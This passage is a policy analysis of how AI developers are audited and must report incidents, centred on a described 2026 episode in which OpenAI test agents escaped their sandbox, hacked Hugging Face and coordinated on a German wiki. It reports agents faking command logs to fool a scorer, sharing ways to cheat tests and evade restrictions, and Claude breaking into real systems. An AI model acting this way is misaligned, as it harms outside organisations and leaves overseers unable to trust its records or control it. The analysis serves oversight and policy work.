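The more serious weakness is that an investigator needs a lead. Every inquiry into the July escapes could build on Hugging Face's account of the break-in. If a developer left a failed test for dangerous biological knowledge out of its reports, nobody outside the company could publish such an account, and an attorney general would have no particular reason to send a subpoena. The FTC could use a section 6(b) order to ask about such tests in advance, but it has not yet announced one on frontier safety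 testing.

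## Independent auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Supporters of independent auditing and evaluation inside AI companies want experts from outside both government and the industry to check the companies' claims and report what they find. Experts already working inside a developer could find leads that an outside investigator lacks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit small teams of these experts, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

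### The case for outside experts

Governments have too few people who can interpret agent logs. Most people with that skill work for developers or for a handful of small research organisations. If developers have to give those organisations access, the state can use their expertise without employing them, and companies or donors pay for the work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a different reason. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the secret material and publish a conclusion.

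Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also leave out the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its models run. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, sells this kind of work, but the argument applies equally to a government that tests only finished models.

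Independent evaluators inside a company can also find mistakes it made in good faith. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

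### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) judged it very similar to the California and New York laws except for its audit requirement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

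*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that Illinois requires each large developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law firm Akerman says the central question is whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols", meaning their frontier AI frameworks. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models.

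Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will investigate every alert about an agent in testing and tell a senior manager about serious ones. An auditor could list the year's alerts, pick a sample, and ask who looked at each one and whom they told. This check might well have found the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed on 27 June, but an annual audit could have found it many months too late. If the framework didn't cover alerts, the developer would have complied whatever its staff did with them. A developer can therefore pass this kind of audit more easily if its framework is weak.

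Illinois lawmakers also included rules on access and on how audit results are reported, kept and published, according to LegiScan. Cooley (2026) describes the law as part of a broader move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Act also protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for them, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, so evidence can also come from employees, such as one who knows that the company doctored a record.

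It is much less clear who will do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column republished in the Chicago Tribune (2026), objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Financial auditors, by contrast, pass exams, follow detailed standards and can lose their licences. Big accounting and consulting firms could supply the staff and procedures, but they have little experience of testing frontier models. METR and Apollo have the experience but few people. Illinois has until 2028 to find out whether these groups can work together or whether one of them can develop what it lacks.

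California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed some of these questions. It would have required annual audits from 2026 and given auditors access to unredacted materials. A state agency would have written rules to protect the auditors' independence. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, an amount that would hurt a small nonprofit but be trivial for a global consulting firm.

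A false audit report can come from a dishonest auditor or from a developer that gave an honest auditor false records. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from California and New York and, like New York, sets a separate penalty for repeat violations. An auditor who knowingly signs a false report could also face an ordinary fraud claim from people who relied on it, but might worry more about losing other clients.

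### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Voluntary arrangements have come before the audits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

METR had already tried a lighter version of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the models' raw reasoning (chain of thought). The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

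Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's employee-like access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

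On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

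Anthropic kept its promise not to veto, but readers have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

OpenAI's programme started a month later and is more restrictive. OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

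Apollo's engagement is the longer of the two whose length is public. A team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

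Transluce's terms are the most fully public. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant each request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce gets access to at least one internal-only model and to selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, but says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

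Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in that model's successor, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The full findings would go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can raise the matter inside the company.

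NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted these limits with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, at least for now, though Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

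### What outsiders added on the Hugging Face break-in

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research in July and August is the best test so far of what invited outsiders can do. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days over three visits on OpenAI's premises, answering seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares METR and Redwood's 91-page report with OpenAI's 37-page one.

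OpenAI's report included neither the agents' messages nor the prompt that set them to work. Wijk and colleagues quoted the agents' messages and reasoning and described how the agents had organised themselves. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and one that called itself PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

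The outsiders also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected press accounts that had described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had found them. For the same reason, some agents practised faking the records of their own commands. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained successful fakes, all small in scale. These fakes are worrying for anyone who plans to check a developer by reading its logs.

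In other respects, OpenAI's report disclosed more, including the sightings in May and the dismissed alert in June. The investigators could not examine these because OpenAI had limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own response was also outside the scope. Their work therefore explains what the agents did but cannot establish when OpenAI knew about it.

The investigators also had to persist to get the right records. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators sampled messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

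OpenAI then invited the team back and provided a much fuller set, from which the team traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them. The team did not discover until this third visit that agents had successfully faked commands. If OpenAI had ended the work after the planned two days, the public would have received a much less complete account. This could have happened without anyone lying, and OpenAI's staff may not have known how incomplete the first set was.

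The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the humans missed for some time. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its discoveries. Still, the team published a detailed account of those limits, which companies' own reports rarely include.

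### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners at the largest national banks year-round. They sit among the staff and can ask for almost anything, and only this part of the comparison fits.

Federal law entitles examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to examine all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime, and the bank cannot make them leave. They report to an agency that can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove an executive. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

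| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OCC bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | All of the bank's affairs |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Any record; testimony under oath |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can have material redacted; nothing on internal-only models | Mostly confidential to the agency and the bank |
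| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Banks pay fees that the agency sets |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, by dropping a voluntary commitment | Ends after six weeks unless OpenAI agrees to more | The agency |

The public learns more from METR than it would from an OCC examiner, whose findings usually stay secret. Even examiners with legal powers can miss trouble, and six people at Anthropic should expect to miss things too, however skilled they are. The OCC had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a London trading unit lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners.

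### Who pays and who can end the access

In the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges wrote that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

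METR depends less on money from the companies it examines than an ordinary auditor does. It took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free model access. In August METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could manage financially without any one company's goodwill.

However, METR still needs companies to let it in. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But this pressure can exist without any threat from OpenAI, and larger donations would not remove it.

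Auditors in Illinois will face a long-standing conflict of interest, because the developers they audit hire them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues in 2013, tested a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

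This is strong evidence that it matters who hires the auditor. Illinois could copy much of the design by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. But the study covered hundreds of factories, while only a few companies would count as large frontier developers, and perhaps equally few organisations could audit them well. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a safeguard was adequate. Rechecking would work best for narrow claims, such as whether staff escalated an alert.

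Other remedies concern the terms on which evaluators work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which typically restrict staff from moving between an auditor and the company it checked. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If many evaluators did this, readers could see which developer gave the least access.

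Apollo's four months with transcripts and staff would come close to the moderate level in Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale of audits. An audit at that level can miss undisclosed training runs, and a company that wanted to hide a run would be unlikely to volunteer for the deeper audit needed to find it. Using more evaluators also gives thieves more targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

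Governments could learn more from the existing arrangements by reading the unredacted reports, which contain evidence the public cannot see. The European Commission could probably request one from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act, and the FTC could send a demand to the evaluator. But developers might respond by showing evaluators less or inviting fewer of them. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove that option. The EU already has such a duty for the independent experts its officials appoint, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit the evaluators now in their offices.

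## Whether reporting duties reach unreleased models

Checking a report is only possible if a company has to file one, and it is not clear that any law required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. A reporting duty is doubtful in California mainly because the break-in injured nobody, and in the EU mainly because OpenAI was running an internal test and had never released the model that did most of the damage. In both places, whether the law covers a model also depends heavily on how much compute went into training it, and the developer supplies that figure.

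### Critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, frontier developers must tell Cal OES about critical safety incidents. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis from July. The Act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds of incident:

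1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage).
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

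SB 53's incident-reporting duties apply whether or not the model is on sale, and developers must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. But the law covers very little of what can go wrong with unreleased models.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly falls outside the first three categories. Even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights, nobody was injured. The financial damage was limited. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but that caused no bodily injury either. Similarly, a developer would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of its best model if the theft had not yet hurt anyone. Legislators chose this limit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that they had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

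The deception category doesn't require any harm, but an incident has to meet all of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt about each:

- **Deception against the developer.** The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This condition is arguably met. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and as far as anyone knows it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
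- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to show. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage, and this incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

Evidence on the first condition has become stronger since then. The outside investigators reported in August that some agents had faked records of their own commands because they believed an automated scorer would check their methods. That looks like deception, although OpenAI could argue that a scorer is part of a test and not one of its "controls or monitoring". The Act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. A prosecutor could point to this but would still have to connect the incident to a foreseeable risk of harm on the scale the Act requires.

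The Act's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in stating that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Cal OES nonetheless reached the same result when its deputy director told legislators that the break-in fell below the threshold.

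Arnold and Llerena also object that the conditions put things in the wrong order. A developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has increased, but the report is meant to get that information to the government. The developer is also the first to decide whether the conditions apply. If it interprets them narrowly and files nothing, Cal OES may never learn there was anything to dispute.

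There is a decent argument for a narrow definition. Agents in testing set off many alerts, most of them presumably harmless, and an emergency office with a small AI staff could not read a report on each. To deal with this, Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed ones only for the most serious. Companies could combine minor incidents in periodic reports. The test would be whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure.

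That seems a better design, especially since SB 53 requires so little. If OpenAI had owed a report on the Hugging Face incident, it could have complied with a few sentences giving the date, the reason the incident qualified, and the facts that agents had broken into another company's systems and that this had happened during internal use. Cal OES would not have learned how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, which safeguards OpenAI had turned off, or whether staff had seen earlier warnings.

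### Summaries of risk from internal use

Under SB 53, developers owe a public transparency report only when they make a model available to outsiders, so OpenAI's research prototype would never need one. But the state has a second source of information about internal models, because large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using them internally.

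A developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one, and the Act does not define "reasonable" or require the agency to approve the schedule. Even three months is a long time for an internal model. OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the break-in began on 11 July. A summary sent at the end of June could honestly have omitted the whole problem, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand it. On an annual schedule, a developer could train a model, use it heavily and replace it before Cal OES received a summary.

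The summary also depends on an assessment that the developer designs. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, but the Act sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule gives companies a reason to assess less. A company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour may have alarming results to summarise, while one that runs a few easy tests can send a short, reassuring summary.

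Cal OES may not be able to do much with an alarming summary either. The provision that lets it pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of government does not mention summaries of internal risk. The agency must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and its annual public report covers only incidents. Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing hard to understand, because assessments of internal models are among the most likely sources of information important to national security.

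### The EU's duty and its research exemption

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company whose model falls into the systemic-risk category to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking it.

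The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists the other deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

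A cyberattack on another company fits the five-day rule far better than it fits any of California's categories. If OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, as its report states, a first notice would have been due by 25 July. If it knew on 16 July, as two people told Reuters, the deadline would have been 21 July. EU officials said OpenAI informed the Commission before going public on 21 July, so it probably met the deadline on either account, though it may not have owed the notice at all.

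Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's August analysis for the think tank cep, concluded that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also supports this conclusion, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI described its model as a research prototype, which matches that wording almost exactly.

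Küsters does not think this exemption is sensible. Developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, so the exemption removes the reporting duty when those tests are most likely to go wrong. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that people familiar with the Commission's preparations said the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption. The Commission has not publicly adopted this view.

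The EU AI Act gives some support to the view that reporting duties reach unreleased models. Besides incident reporting, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from a model's development. The reference to development would seem to add nothing if everything before release were exempt. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, discusses models that companies use only internally, then immediately states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

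The exemption may also fit one of OpenAI's models better than the other. Arnold and Llerena describe only the stronger model as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the European market in July, OpenAI could not easily call the exercise pre-release testing of that model.

On the wording alone, the narrow reading looks stronger for the research prototype. The Commission would have a better chance arguing from risk assessment, particularly if it can rely on GPT-5.6 Sol. But winning that argument would not necessarily oblige anyone to report the next escape, because a company can breach its duty to assess risks without owing an incident report. The Commission would then have to learn of the incident some other way before it could ask questions like those it sent in October.

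OpenAI's report on another incident did little to clarify the law. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it had done so, according to The Next Web. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to state precisely what measures a company planned to take.

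Nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applies. It is also not public whether the agents were running on a released model. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution, without accepting that it was required to.

### Coverage depends on the developer's own figure

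SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough. California has no similar way to cover a model below its threshold.

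On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training trends in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore not be frontier models under California law.

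That depends on whether Anthropic counted the same things as the law. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, accounts for a growing share of the work. The EU's preamble covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model.

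A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had clarified on X that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. If so, it broadly matches California's method. Whether it would match the EU's is less certain:

| | Amount | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating synthetic data |
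|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Included | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations | Included | Included |
| Anthropic's figure | Less than 10<sup>26</sup> for most 2026 models | Included, according to McCandlish | Unclear |

Whether a model is covered could depend on how the law treats synthetic data. Suppose a developer trains a large internal model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, uses it to generate training data, and then trains a smaller model on that data with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The large model is a frontier model in California even if no customer ever sees it. The smaller model may be nearly as capable at many tasks, but it is not a frontier model there unless a court decides that the computation used to generate the data counts as training. In the EU, the smaller model is over the threshold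 either way.

Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained even one model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or had started training one that it intended to take past that point. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, and a commenter replying to backslashN thought the largest probably exceeded that threshold. But many of the Act's duties apply model by model. Developers must provide transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models. For other models, SB 53 only encourages incident reports.

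If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations escaped from a test and injured someone, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell Cal OES. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers only risk from frontier models. Anthropic might well report the incident and publish its safety tests anyway, but it would do so voluntarily.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is above the threshold. The same commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the first stage of training its Opus 4 models. After Kaplan's post, Nesov thought some of those models were probably below 10<sup>26</sup>. So an informed estimate from public evidence may have been too high by a factor of three or more, enough to put a model in the wrong legal category. An agency would need training records or data from the chips to do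 much better.

The threshold will also cover a smaller share of capable models over time if developers keep finding ways to train them with less compute. Kaplan argues that compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes deciding when developers should slow down by looking at a finished model's abilities, how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measures are more closely related to danger than compute is, but they are awkward as a legal threshold because a company can't know the results before training, and an outsider would need access to the model to check them.

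### A ruling, an amendment or a Commission decision

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The review could help with the compute problem, but it does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. The department can only advise. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators dropped an earlier plan to let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, so any change has to go through the legislature.

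On 18 November the state recommended a broader amendment that would expand incident reporting and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopted both changes, the state would hear about far more internal failures and would not have to rely only on developers' accounts of them. The changes may take a while, because California bills usually take effect the following January, which would mean January 2028 for one passed in 2027 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). An urgent bill can take effect sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

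A court could clarify the existing definition only in a case whose outcome depended on it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so the judge may never need to decide what counts as deceiving a developer or materially increasing catastrophic risk. Starting in January, a dispute in New York or Illinois could raise the same questions. A ruling there would not bind California's courts, though lawyers would cite it.

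The EU may get an answer sooner, because the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. If it later found that either company had broken the Act during a pre-release test, it would have to explain why the exemption did not apply. For the meantime, Küsters suggests the simpler step of using the code of practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to set out how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release testing. Companies could start using such a channel quickly, but neither the code nor guidance can extend the Act. A company that disagreed with the Commission's reading of Article 2(8) could challenge a decision against it in the EU's courts, which have the final say on what the exemption covers.

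## How missing and inaccurate reports have come to light

If the law doesn't require a report, or a company leaves something out of one, officials learn of the problem only when someone finds it. In the known cases from 2026, the first to find the problem were mostly victims, volunteers and the companies themselves, and rarely government agencies.

### Corrections after the Hugging Face break-in

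Hugging Face itself discovered the July break-in and published the news five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. OpenAI then revised its account several times. Dubach lists some of the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that its newer model, Astra, had not taken part. The August report moved the date of the first warning signs back to May.

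Hugging Face also had to correct its account. It clarified that the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents had spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. On 30 July it also clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI had based its evaluation on, had played no part in OpenAI's exercise. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to mislead on either point, so mistakes in an early report are weak evidence of bad faith. Dubach argues that dated corrections are healthy and that silent changes would be the real failure. That seems fair for details that took weeks of forensic work, but it is a weaker excuse for the May sightings, because the evidence was inside OpenAI all along.

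State officials relied partly on news reports. In a joint letter to OpenAI on 4 August, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several states complained that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated. The letter cited articles by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May, OpenAI's agents began using it to swap ways to cheat on tests and get around the company's restrictions. The site's moderator noticed the flood of posts and started deleting pages in June. An agent then directed the others to a backup page. But nobody publicly connected the posts with OpenAI.

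The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found a website in late August while searching the web for stray AI agents, and rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But a prankster could have chosen those names, and many companies use Microsoft's cloud. The researchers also saw repeated visits from OpenAI employees, which were stronger evidence of a link.

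Reuters published the findings on 4 September, along with information that outsiders could not have found online. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to the version carried by Geo News, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it.

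OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when. OpenAI also did not immediately answer when Satter, a Reuters reporter, asked why it had waited.

In its defence, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model did not do what people intended, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* called this partly right, because the EU code's deadlines don't clearly cover such a case. Another article in The Next Web was more critical, arguing that OpenAI had been publishing general categories of risk, such as Astra sometimes evading oversight, while withholding specific instances.

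The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI left a direct question unanswered. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask whether the company knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan, it refused to answer. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report, but the date is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company sent it before or after learning that Reuters had the story.

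The Next Web concluded that the EU has a detection problem, because outside researchers caught the activity and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office did. But if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI had also detected it and chose not to say so, which better monitoring would not have fixed.

People found more cases once they knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding new sites where agents had gathered. By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had reported 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages, shared data or taken other unauthorised actions. Later that month, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

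### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic began looking through its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had been misconfigured and was connected to the internet.

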